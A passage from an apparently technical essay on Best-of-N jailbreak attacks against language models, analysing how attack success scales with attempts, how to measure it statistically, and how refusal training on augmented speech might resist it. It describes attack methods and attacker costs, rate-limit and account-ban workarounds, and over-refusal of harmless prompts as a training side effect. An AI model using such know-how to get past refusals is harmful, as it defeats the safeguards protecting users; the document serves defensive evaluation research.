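A developer who tested each defense with 100 attempts per request would choose the tenfold shift and would probably conclude that halving the slope had achieved nothing. Against an attacker who makes a million attempts, the shift is the worst of the three defenses. The curves for the shift and the halved slope cross at 10,000 attempts, which is more than the maximum of 7,200 that Hughes and colleagues used for audio. At that maximum, the two defenses differ by only 2 percentage points, or about three of the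 159 requests.

The difference is clearer in the number of attempts the attacker needs. The attack reaches a 50% success rate on the untrained model after about 2,900 attempts. The tenfold shift raises that to 29,000 and the halved slope to 84,000. To reach 90%, the attacker needs about 1.5 million attempts on the untrained model, 15 million after the shift and 24 billion after the slope is halved. *Statistical Estimation* proposes reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, because this number captures the slope as well as the starting point.

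Rankings do reverse in practice, although the clearest example involves two attacks on one model, not two defenses. *Statistical Estimation* compared random text augmentation with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that gets past refusals. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on the first attempt, but random augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 93% for random augmentation and 75% for ADV-LLM. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt per request would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the more dangerous attack.

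The better defense also depends on who is attacking. The attack success rate at large N describes a patient attacker who keeps returning to the same requests. A provider also has to worry about large numbers of people who each try once or twice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the relevant quantity the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model responds once to each of many queries:

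aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here each *p* belongs to a different query, and the easiest queries contribute most of the risk. With one query from each of the three groups above, the aggregate risk is 10.3%. A tenfold shift cuts it to about 1%, but making only the hardest query immune leaves it at 10.3%. Training that protects only the hard requests could therefore hinder a patient attacker but do almost nothing about casual misuse.

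### Practical and absolute immunity

An exact zero is implausible for a model that samples its answers. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the standard formula never produces a zero. With ordinary sampling, any answer the model can write therefore has some chance of appearing, though that chance may be extremely small. Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to the same text queries and found that many queries had a nonzero chance, often below 1%, of producing the behavior they were testing for, even some that the model refused most of the time.

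Some systems discard the least likely words before sampling, and at temperature 0 there is almost no sampling left. The chance of a harmful answer to a particular recording can then be zero or very nearly zero, but *p* is zero only if every recording the attacker's program might produce fails. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful inputs at temperature 0, each tended either to work almost every time or to fail almost every time, so an attacker can still succeed if the random augmentation happens to produce a recording that works.

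Absolute immunity is more plausible if something other than the model's own sampling blocks the answer. *Statistical Estimation* mentions hard refusals, safety filters and constrained decoding, which limits the words a model can produce. Even a filter can make mistakes, and one that processes the altered recording may be sensitive to the same changes in sound as the model. Fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee immunity. If augmented refusal training produced a ceiling, the requests responsible for it would probably have a very small *p*, not a *p* of zero.

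This may not matter for a long time. Suppose training divided *p* by a million for a random half of the requests. Up to about a million attempts, the curve would look almost exactly like one with a 50% ceiling. By 100 million attempts, the success rate would be 56% and still rising. At one attempt per second, that many attempts would take more than three years for each unbroken request.

How small *p* needs to be depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. When *p* is much smaller than 1/N, the chance of success within N attempts is about N × *p*. To keep that chance below 1% over 7,200 attempts, *p* must be below about 1 in 720,000. Over a million attempts, *p* must be below about 1 in 100 million.

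Several things limit the number of attempts:

- **Cost.** In 2024, it cost Hughes and colleagues only $9 to run the text version of the attack on GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request. At the same price per attempt, allowing up to a million would cost at most $90,000. That would deter many people, but not a well-funded group.
- **Rate limits.** An attacker restricted to one attempt per second could make 7,200 in two hours, but a million would take more than 11 days.
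- **Account bans.** If a provider closed each account after 100 suspicious requests, 7,200 attempts would require 72 accounts and a million would require 10,000.

The last two are illustrations, since providers differ in how quickly they notice repeated attempts and how easily a banned user can return. They also work better combined with training than alone. A limit of 100 attempts does little to stop a request with a *p* of 1 in 50, but almost always stops one with a *p* of 1 in a million. None of this helps with a model like DiVA, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching, so the attacker is limited only by time and computing power.

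A request can also be practically immune for one attacker but not for a provider's users as a whole. If *p* is 1 in 100 million, someone who makes 100 attempts has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If a million people each make 100 attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues make a similar point that developers may test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but the model will then answer billions.

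### What the level and slope describe

Existing models differ in both *a* and *b*. In the text fits by Schaeffer and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have almost the same slope, about 0.3, but levels of 3.4 and 6.2. An attacker needs roughly eight times as many attempts on Gemini 1.5 Flash to get the same success rate, so the difference looks like a shift. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same level, 3.6, but slopes of 0.40 and 0.49, so success rises more slowly on GPT-4o.

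However, the same model can have very different constants under different attacks. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, *Statistical Estimation* fitted a slope of 0.81 for random text augmentation and 1.44 for ADV-LLM, using the same requests and automatic judge. With a stricter judge, the slopes were 0.54 and 1.01. The paper warns that its fitted values are specific to the set of requests and the attack, and are "not universal constants".

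The slope depends on how many very hard requests the test set contains. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark design may partly explain why power laws appear at all, since benchmark builders deliberately include problems of varying difficulty and avoid making the benchmark too easy or too hard. Removing the 20 hardest requests from a test set would make the curve steeper at large N without any change to the model. To tell whether training changed the slope, a developer therefore has to use the same requests, attack and judge before and after training.

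Keeping the attack the same also limits what we can conclude from the result, because a real attacker can switch to a better one. When Hughes and colleagues combined random augmentation with another jailbreak technique, the combined attack needed up to 250 times fewer attempts on audio to match the original attack's final success rate. An improvement that large would more than cancel a tenfold shift.

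## Measuring the curve before and after training

To measure how training changed the curve, a developer has to estimate it for both the original and trained models, precisely enough to compare the two. This gets harder as the model improves, because fewer attacks succeed and the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real successes.

### From recorded attempts to a fitted line

The raw data for each request are a list of attempts, each marked as a failure or a success. Counting how many requests have succeeded by each attempt gives a jagged curve that depends on the chance timing of the successes. Hughes and colleagues smoothed it by bootstrapping, which means resampling existing data instead of repeating the experiment. They drew each request's recorded attempts in a new random order, stopping at a success, and averaged 100 such runs. They used the spread among the runs to calculate the error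 bars.

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the power law turns it into a straight line:

log(−log(attack success rate)) = log *a* − *b* × log N

Hughes and colleagues fitted this line by ordinary linear regression, using values of N spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale so that the thousands of points at large N would not dominate. Forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts had average errors of 2.5 percentage points for audio, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images.

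The error bars don't include the uncertainty from the choice of requests. They come from reordering the attempts on the same 159 requests, and a different 159 would have given a different curve. When the success rate is near 50%, this adds a 95% margin of about 8 points either way.

Treating unbroken requests as unbreakable makes forecasts too low, so Hughes and colleagues tried giving each one a small random *p*, between the lowest value estimated for a broken request and about a thirtieth of that. On text, this cut the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on images, it overestimated attack success by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the hardest cases to break. A model would resemble these cases after successful refusal training, so the correction is least reliable for the post-training forecasts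 that a defender most needs.

Stopping at the first success causes a subtler error. If a request's true *p* is 1 in 1,000 but an attack happens to succeed on the 50th attempt, reordering the attempts gives an estimated 1 in 50 chance of success on the first. Averaged over many runs, the first-attempt estimate for that request would be about 0.7%, seven times too high. This raises the early part of the curve and makes the slope look too flat. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the more general point that stopping based on the judge's verdicts can change which answers the model generates.

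The remedy is to run every request for the same number of attempts, whatever happens. There is then an exact formula for the average over all possible orders, so no simulation is needed. If a request has *s* successes in *n* attempts,

estimated success within N attempts = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, N) / C(*n*, N)

where C(*n*, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts out of *n*. The formula works only up to N = *n*, and going further requires a model of some kind.

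Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that fitting a straight line is a poor choice. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and equally precise, but all the points on a success curve come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. The data also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of N larger than those tested. The standard errors that regression software reports for *a* and *b* are therefore unreliable. Kazdan and colleagues also found that a fitted line often predicted success rates above 100%. They describe a version in which the success rate itself is a power of N, whereas the formula above can't exceed 100%.

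### Fitting the spread of difficulty

The alternative is to estimate how *p* varies among requests and calculate the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with a known slope, and their estimates of *b* had roughly a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues later found that their version consistently underestimated success at large N because of how it grouped values of *p* into bins.

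SABER, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoids the bins. It makes *n* attempts at each request and counts the successes, *k*. It then assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution across requests, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two constants, α and β. Near zero, the density is proportional to *p* to the power α − 1, which is the condition for a power law with α as the slope *b*.

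Next, the method finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The probability of *k* successes in *n* attempts is

C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. This "Beta-binomial" formula averages over every *p* that the request might have. A request with no successes in 100 attempts therefore counts as evidence for a range of small values, not as proof that *p* is zero.

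The last step extrapolates from the success rate actually measured at *n* attempts, which the paper calls anchoring:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at *n*) × (*n*/N)^α

For example, if the attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

The paper tested SABER on 12 combinations of text attack, target model and judge. When SABER used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, its average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The baseline treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. The gap mostly reflects the error this assumption causes. SABER's anchored version also beat a straight-line fit, but the gap doesn't measure that advantage. Its two largest errors were for random text augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini,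 where the forecasts were 3 and 6 points too low.

The fitted constants also explain why the two attacks had swapped ranks by the 15th attempt. On average, ADV-LLM had a higher *p* than random augmentation (27% against 15%) but a lower α (0.16 against 0.37).

The Beta distribution is an approximation that passed the paper's statistical checks in 9 of the 12 combinations, but it is convenient for comparing a model before and after training. Dividing every *p* by ten, a pure shift, multiplies β by about ten and leaves α unchanged. Flattening the curve lowers α.

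A large β can also make the extrapolation formula inaccurate, because the formula assumes that *n* is much larger than β. In the paper's tests β never exceeded about 16, but a well-trained model could have a β in the hundreds. If α were 0.3 and β were 600, the average *p* would be about 1 in 2,000. The true success rate would be 4.5% after 100 attempts and 25.5% after 1,000, but the formula would predict 52% after 1,000. The paper's correction, which adds roughly β to each number of attempts, fixes this example but makes the forecast depend on a good estimate of β, which anchoring was supposed to avoid.

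### What a run without successes can show

If a request fails 7,200 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its *p* is below about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400. A request just under that limit would almost certainly succeed within a million attempts. To keep the risk under 1% over a million attempts, *p* must be below 1 in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million consecutive failures. A developer can count the requests that never succeeded but can't tell which are nearly breakable and which are practically immune, and the slope at large N depends on that difference.

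Even when some requests succeed, having fewer successes makes the slope less certain. The formulas in *Statistical Estimation* give a rough interval for the earlier example, which had 159 requests, a slope of 0.3 and a success rate of 59% at 7,200 attempts. Assuming a Beta distribution and a perfect judge, the 95% interval for *b* would run from about 0.22 to 0.38. After a tenfold shift that left the slope unchanged, it would run from about 0.14 to 0.46, which is wide enough to include half the original slope. Quadrupling the number of requests would halve the width.

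A success rate at a fixed number of attempts needs a confidence interval too. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak defenses, uses the Wilson score interval because the usual formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If none of 159 requests succeeds, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 2.4%.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

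All of this assumes that recorded successes are real. If the judge wrongly flags even one harmless answer in 1,000, it would produce about seven false successes over 7,200 attempts at each request. A model that never complied would then appear to fail on practically every request in the test.

Such a judge also makes improvement look smaller than it is. If training lowers a request's *p* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the judge's false flags raise the measured values to 1.1% and 0.11%, so a hundredfold gain looks tenfold. False flags also give the hardest requests nearly the same apparent *p*, which makes the curve look too steep, as happened with Biroli's main judge. Training that flattened the curve could therefore appear not to have done so.

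Real judges can be much worse than this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, all from four open text models. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, even though partial compliance counted as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them were wrong. In one comparison of attacks, random text augmentation had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterward.

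*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If a share *r* of flagged answers is harmful and a request has *K* flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴷ. With an *r* of 20%, the chance is 20% for one flagged answer, 49% for three and 89% for ten. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may well misread similar ones.

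In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), this correction lowered measured success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still succeeded far more often than sampling a single answer. Most of the runs contained several harmful answers, so a few false flags made little difference. Well-trained models give fewer harmful answers, so false flags matter more. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that a similar correction lowered the measured rate most on the more robust of its models, which had been trained with a safety method called circuit breaking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adds that such training can make a model produce gibberish instead of harmful content, which may confuse judges further. A developer therefore can't measure *r* on the original model and apply it to the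 trained one.

Hughes and colleagues used automatic filters as well as human review. The filters rejected answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that barely differed from the request, and answers containing phrases typical of a model trying to decode a strange input. This saves a lot of reading but could discard a short harmful answer. People then checked the remaining answers, but the attack on those requests had already stopped. If the attack instead runs to the end on every request, a reviewer who rejects one flagged answer can move on to the next. With one false flag per 1,000 answers, a full run on 159 requests would leave about 1,100 false flags to read, which is tedious but feasible.

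### A controlled comparison

An experiment to answer the question would need three versions of one audio language model: the original, one fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests in clean recordings, and one fine-tuned on the same requests with random augmentations. Without the version trained on clean recordings, a developer couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the augmentations or from additional training to refuse spoken requests. Both fine-tuned versions should therefore get the same number of examples, the same harmless requests and the same amount of computation. Fine-tuning is partly random, so it would be best to train several copies of each.

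All the versions would then face the same attack, with the same recordings in the same order. Comparing them request by request removes some of the variation caused by differences in difficulty. None of the test requests, or close paraphrases of them, should appear in training. The test should also include speakers, background clips and some kinds of sound change that were not used in training. Hughes and colleagues used a single clip each of noise, speech and music throughout their attack, and a model trained and tested on the same three clips might learn to refuse whenever one of them was present.

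With 159 requests and 7,200 attempts each, three versions would produce 3.4 million answers. Given the wide intervals calculated above, 600 requests would be a better target, which would bring the total to 13 million. Concentrating on hard requests could reduce the number of attempts needed. Kazdan and colleagues always make the next attempt on the request with the fewest successes so far, because measuring an easy request more precisely adds almost nothing to the estimate of success at large N. In simulations, this did as well as or better than spreading attempts evenly. *Statistical Estimation* found that uneven numbers of attempts made forecasts worse, but it had assigned them at random. Of the two fits, only the Beta-binomial can handle unequal numbers of attempts.

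The reviewers shouldn't know which version produced an answer. *Breaking the Assumptions* had three people check a sample of its judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote, which would work here too. The reviewers should also read some answers the judge did not flag, because a trained model might comply in a style the judge misses.

The developer can get confidence intervals on *a* and *b* by resampling whole requests, with all their attempts, and refitting every version's curve to each new sample. Using the same resampled requests for all versions also gives an interval for the change in each constant. The two estimates tend to be correlated, since *a* describes a single attempt and a small error in the slope changes it a lot. Reporting the success rate at a middling number of attempts would also help.

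The developer can also compare the models without assuming a power law, which matters if Biroli is right that the slope drifts. For each success rate, the developer divides the number of attempts needed on the model trained on augmented speech by the number needed on the model trained on clean speech. A tenfold shift gives a ratio of about 10 at every success rate. With the halved slope in the previous section's example, the ratio would be about 5 at a 30% success rate and 29 at 50%. If a random half of the requests became immune, the ratio would be about 17 at 30%, and the attack's success rate would never exceed 50%.

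A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all these measures, so the test also has to include harmless requests with the same augmentations.

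## How refusals are trained on augmented speech

Training needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, just as testing does, because a model that only receives altered recordings when it should refuse can learn to refuse anything that sounds odd, whatever the words are. Augmented refusal training therefore applies the same random changes to two sets of spoken requests, harmful ones that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer.

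### The training loop

People can voice the requests, or a text-to-speech program can do it more cheaply. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) used text-to-speech in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*. They gathered harmful questions and matching refusals from four text collections and ran the questions through two text-to-speech programs, using between 2 and 26 synthetic voices for each one. This produced about 6,600 recordings, or four hours of speech. Their harmless set had 160,000 spoken instructions (150 hours) with helpful answers. Hughes and colleagues have released their human recordings.

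Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program picks a recording from one of the two sets, along with its target answer.
2. It draws a random augmentation and applies it to the recording.
3. It calculates how probable the model considers the target answer, given the altered recording.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable.

The program draws a new augmentation each time it uses a recording, so the model almost never receives the same sound twice. A hundred passes over 6,600 recordings would give it about 660,000 different sounds.

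The whole procedure minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = E[−log P(refusal | *t*(*x*))] + λ × E[−log P(helpful answer | *t*(*x*′))]

Here *x* is a recording of a harmful request, *x*′ is a recording of a harmless one, and *t* is the random augmentation. E is the average over requests and augmentations. The developer chooses the constant λ, which sets the weight of helpful answers relative to refusals.

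Alexos and colleagues alternated between the terms, making one pass through the harmful set and then one through the harmless set. Unlike the loop above, their method altered the harmful speech with a gradient-based search, described below, and left the harmless speech unaltered. A model trained that way could learn to treat traces of the search as a reason to refuse.

### What a small loss still permits

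Training on random augmentations is suited to defending against this attacker because the first term averages over the same distribution of sounds that the attacker draws from. To be cautious, suppose that every failure to refuse counts as a success for the attacker, even a harmless one such as a reply that the audio was unclear. Then *q*, the chance of success with one particular recording, is also the chance that the model fails to refuse it, and *p* is still the average of *q* over the augmentations.

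Now let *L* be the request's average refusal loss, meaning the average of −log(1 − *q*). Because this function curves upward, its average is at least as large as its value at the average *q* (a result called Jensen's inequality). So *L* is at least −log(1 − *p*), which gives

chance that the model refuses all N attempts = (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≥ e^(−N × *L*)

Lowering the average loss therefore limits what repeated attempts can achieve, even if training never finds the single worst recording. But the loss has to be extremely small. The next table shows the highest attack success rate that each loss, measured in nats (natural-log units), permits for one request. The figures are exact if the model is equally likely to refuse every altered recording. Otherwise, the attack succeeds less often than shown.

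| Average refusal loss | Failures to refuse per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of success | Success within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 7 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 69 | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 690 | 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 6,900 | 51% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 69,000 | 7% |

Even a loss of 0.01, which would look excellent by most standards, corresponds to about 72 failures in 7,200 attempts. To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding on one request below one half over that many attempts, the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds has to be under about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,400.

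Developers can't get these values from an ordinary training log, because the logged loss depends on the exact wording of the target. If a refusal is 20 words long and the model gives each word a probability of 90%, the loss for the whole refusal is 2.1 nats, even if the model always refuses in one wording or another. Measuring *p* requires sampling answers and checking them.

Averaging the loss over many requests can also be misleading. If all 159 requests have a loss of 0.01, the attack will break all of them. If the loss is 1 on one request in a hundred and almost zero on the rest, the average is the same, but the attack will break only one or two.

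Getting from 1% to 0.01% is also harder than getting from 50% to 1%, because the training signal weakens as *q* falls. If *q* is written as 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is a score that rises as the model becomes more likely to comply, the loss is log(1 + e^*z*) and its slope with respect to *z* is exactly *q*. The slope for a recording with a *q* of 0.01% is therefore a hundredth of the slope for one with a *q* of 1%. In the simplest case, where the score changes in proportion to the slope, *q* eventually falls in inverse proportion to training time, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many steps. Real training software rescales the updates, which helps, but the requests that are easiest to break still account for most of each update.

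Rare failures may not turn up in training. If the model complies with only one in 10,000 altered versions of a recording, a hundred training passes have about a 1% chance of including such a version. Training can remove failures like this only if the model generalizes from the sounds it receives to similar ones.

### Training on the worst of several recordings

To search for failures more actively, worst-of-*k* training draws *k* augmentations of the same recording at each step, calculates the loss on each and trains only on the one with the highest loss.

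This idea comes from image recognition. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a larger and harder collection. They rotated the pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. They then measured accuracy on one random change and on the worst of 775 combinations covering the whole range. The second test is much like a Best-of-N attack, since a picture counts as a failure if any of its 775 versions fools the classifier.

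| Training | CIFAR-10, one random change | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | ImageNet, one random change | ImageNet, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.9% | 58.9% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 92.4% | 69.2% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation gave most of the improvement, but the classifier still got 9% of pictures wrong after one random change and 41% wrong under at least one of the 775 changes. On ImageNet, random augmentation barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training avoided that loss and raised worst-case accuracy by about 20 points.

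Training took roughly six times as long, because the program runs the classifier on ten versions of each picture before learning from one of them. Some of the benefit may come from trying more versions, so a fair comparison for refusals would give random augmentation the same computing time.

Worst-of-*k* training could be less effective for speech because a language model samples its answers, whereas the image classifiers always give the same answer to the same picture. If a request succeeds mainly by chance in sampling, all *k* recordings have about the same loss, and training on the worst one achieves little. Worst-of-*k* training should help most with requests whose success depends on how the recording sounds.

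The recording with the highest refusal loss may be one that the model can't understand, because the model might reasonably ask the speaker to repeat the words instead of refusing. Worst-of-*k* training would then keep selecting garbled audio and teach the model to refuse noise. A developer could prevent this by discarding any augmented recording that a transcription program can no longer recognize, or by selecting the recording on which a compliant answer is most probable.

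### Gradient-based adversarial training

A developer has access to the model's internals, so they can calculate how to change a sound to make the model more likely to comply. Alexos and colleagues did this for each harmful recording. They chose an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", and repeatedly adjusted the sound wave to make the model more likely to begin its response that way. They took 30 steps for their smaller model and 50 for the larger one, which changed the recording in barely perceptible ways, and then trained the model to refuse the result.

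Each of those steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the method costs far more per example than worst-of-10 training. In exchange, the model practices against a stronger attacker than the one in a Best-of-N attack, who can't see inside the model. (The next section covers how well the trained models did.)

But training against a stronger attacker doesn't guarantee protection against a weaker one who changes the sound in a different way. Engstrom and colleagues also tested classifiers trained against gradient-based changes to individual pixels. Under rotations and shifts, the CIFAR-10 classifier's worst-case accuracy was 6.0%, little better than the 2.8% with standard training. On handwritten digits, the pixel-based training lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on tiny adjustments throughout a sound wave may similarly do little to protect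 against changes in speed or pitch.

Drawing audio augmentation settings at random is probably safer than searching for them with gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search often failed for image rotations and shifts. Against the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, 200 gradient steps left accuracy at 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random changes cut it to 20.1%. The search got stuck on the many small peaks in the loss. An audio augmentation also has only a few settings, and success dropped sharply when Hughes and colleagues slightly changed a working recording, which suggests that the loss is similarly uneven for audio.

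A later paper, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is more favorable to gradient-based adversarial training. It compared 13 training methods across 229 image classifiers. In most cases, adversarial training improved accuracy under random noise more than methods designed for that purpose did, although it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Training for random noise didn't make classifiers robust to directed attacks.

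These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues drew the random noise from the same small region around each image that the gradient search explored. By analogy, gradient-based training on sound waves might protect a model against faint random noise, but there is less reason to expect it to protect against a change of pitch.

### Between the average and the worst case

Training on the average of all augmentations underweights rare failures, but training on the worst possible one can spend effort on sounds that a random attacker would never draw. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, described the range between them with a single formula:

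(E[loss^*s*])^(1/*s*)

When *s* is 1, this is the ordinary average over random changes. As *s* grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest counts.

For small random changes to pixels on CIFAR-10, augmentation lowered the average loss from 0.45 to 0.41 and the worst-case loss from 18.1 to 14.2. Gradient-based adversarial training cut the worst-case loss to 1.4 but raised the average to 0.73, which makes it the worse choice against an attacker who draws changes at random.

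Random augmentation did better for changes such as rotation, scaling and cropping. It cut the average loss from 0.45 to 0.19 and the largest loss the search found from 5.6 to 2.0. This is mildly encouraging for audio augmentations, which also have few settings. However, these losses come from a classification task and are not compliance rates.

Training directly on an intermediate value of *s* is difficult. Rice and colleagues improved robustness this way on handwritten digits, but the method needed too many samples per image to be practical on CIFAR-10. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that *s* has no clear relationship to the resulting model's robustness, which makes the value hard to choose.

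*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a setting that is easier to interpret, a fraction ρ that the developer chooses. Training minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of the random changes. Worst-of-10 training is a rough version of this with ρ at about one tenth.

Their main test on CIFAR-10 measured the share of pictures that a classifier got right under at least 99% of random changes. Standard training and random augmentation both scored 79.2%, gradient-based adversarial training scored 82.3%, and their own method scored 88.6% with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Against a directed gradient-based attack, their method's accuracy was only 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training. A classifier can therefore fail almost completely against a directed attack and still do better than the others against random changes,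 which are what a Best-of-N attacker uses.

But the 99% threshold is much too low for refusals. If a model refused 99% of altered recordings, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts (second row of the table above). Setting ρ to 1 in 10,000 would match the requirement better, but the program would then need about 10,000 augmentations of each recording to expect one from the range it is supposed to train on. Researchers are still working on related methods, as in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), but the number of augmentations needed remains an obstacle for refusals.

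### Consistency training

Another approach is to train the model to respond to an altered input as it already does to the clean one. In image recognition, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) added a penalty for responding differently to the two when training on rotations and shifts. This lowered the worst-case error by about 20% relative to earlier augmentation methods, without more computation.

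Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the idea to refusals in text models. They paired each clean harmful request with versions wrapped in jailbreak text, such as instructions to play a role. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, they could have trained a model to be consistently unsafe.

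They compared two designs. Output-level consistency training records the model's own answer to the clean request and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped version. Activation-level consistency training uses no answers at all. It compares the model's internal activity on the two prompts and minimizes

E[‖*h*(wrapped prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)‖²]

where *h* is the activity of the model in training, *h*₀ is that of a frozen copy from before training, and the average covers every layer. Irpan and colleagues compared only the final stretch of text that the two prompts had in common, because matching every position made the model's behavior go astray.

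On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-level training cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts on the ClearHarm test from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation-level training cut it only to 52.2%. Both methods also made the model answer fewer harmless prompts that look harmful. On two tests of such prompts, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% and from 98.1% to 73.1% with output-level training, and to 81.4% and 95.2% with activation-level training. Part of this drop came from how the team chose among training runs, and they hadn't added harmless examples to prevent it. Combining the two methods did no better than output-level training alone.

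The 2.9% is also a rate per jailbreak prompt. If every attempt at every request had that chance of success, an attacker who kept trying would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts.

The evidence was mixed on whether it helps that the model's own answers are up to date. On the small Gemma 3 4B, training on refusals from an older model reduced jailbreak success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for fresh ones. A developer who already has good written refusals may have no reason to discard them.

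In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) repeated the comparison on five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained each model on about 100 pairs, each made up of a clean harmful request and a jailbreak rewrite of it, plus 100 harmless prompts. The loss again had two terms, one of which applied the same consistency loss to the harmless prompts to keep the model's behavior on them unchanged.

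They then trained a separate language model to attack each defended model and to revise its prompts when earlier ones were refused. A request counted as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded. The last two columns show the loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Broken, no defense | Broken, output-level | Broken, activation-level | MMLU points lost, output-level | MMLU points lost, activation-level |
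|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 2.4 | 5.8 |

Here the activation-level method was usually more robust, but it always reduced MMLU accuracy more. MMLU accuracy is a poor measure of how often a model refuses harmless requests, so the total loss of usefulness may be larger.

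Reasoning may explain why the two studies disagree. Output-level training has to reproduce an entire chain of reasoning as well as the refusal, while activation-level training acts just before the reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing each defended model's reasoning with reasoning that led to compliance. The models with activation-level training still refused at least 98% of the time, but most of those with output-level training often complied. Irpan and colleagues had turned off Gemini's reasoning, so an audio model that answers immediately may behave more like theirs.

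Even the zeros in the table don't establish safety against thousands of attempts. On Qwen3-8B, the attacker failed in all 3,400 attempts at the 85 requests it hadn't practiced on. If every request had the same *p*, this result would still be compatible with a *p* of about 0.09%, and at that rate at least one of 7,200 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

### Pairs of clean and augmented recordings

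Both studies used only text, but output-level training would carry over to speech easily. The developer plays the clean recording of a harmful request to the model, checks that it refuses, and uses that refusal as the target for every augmented version. For harmless requests, the target is the model's normal helpful answer to the clean recording. Because the target stays the same, drawing a new augmentation at each pass adds almost no work. If the model answers a harmful request even in the clean recording, a written refusal is needed as the target instead.

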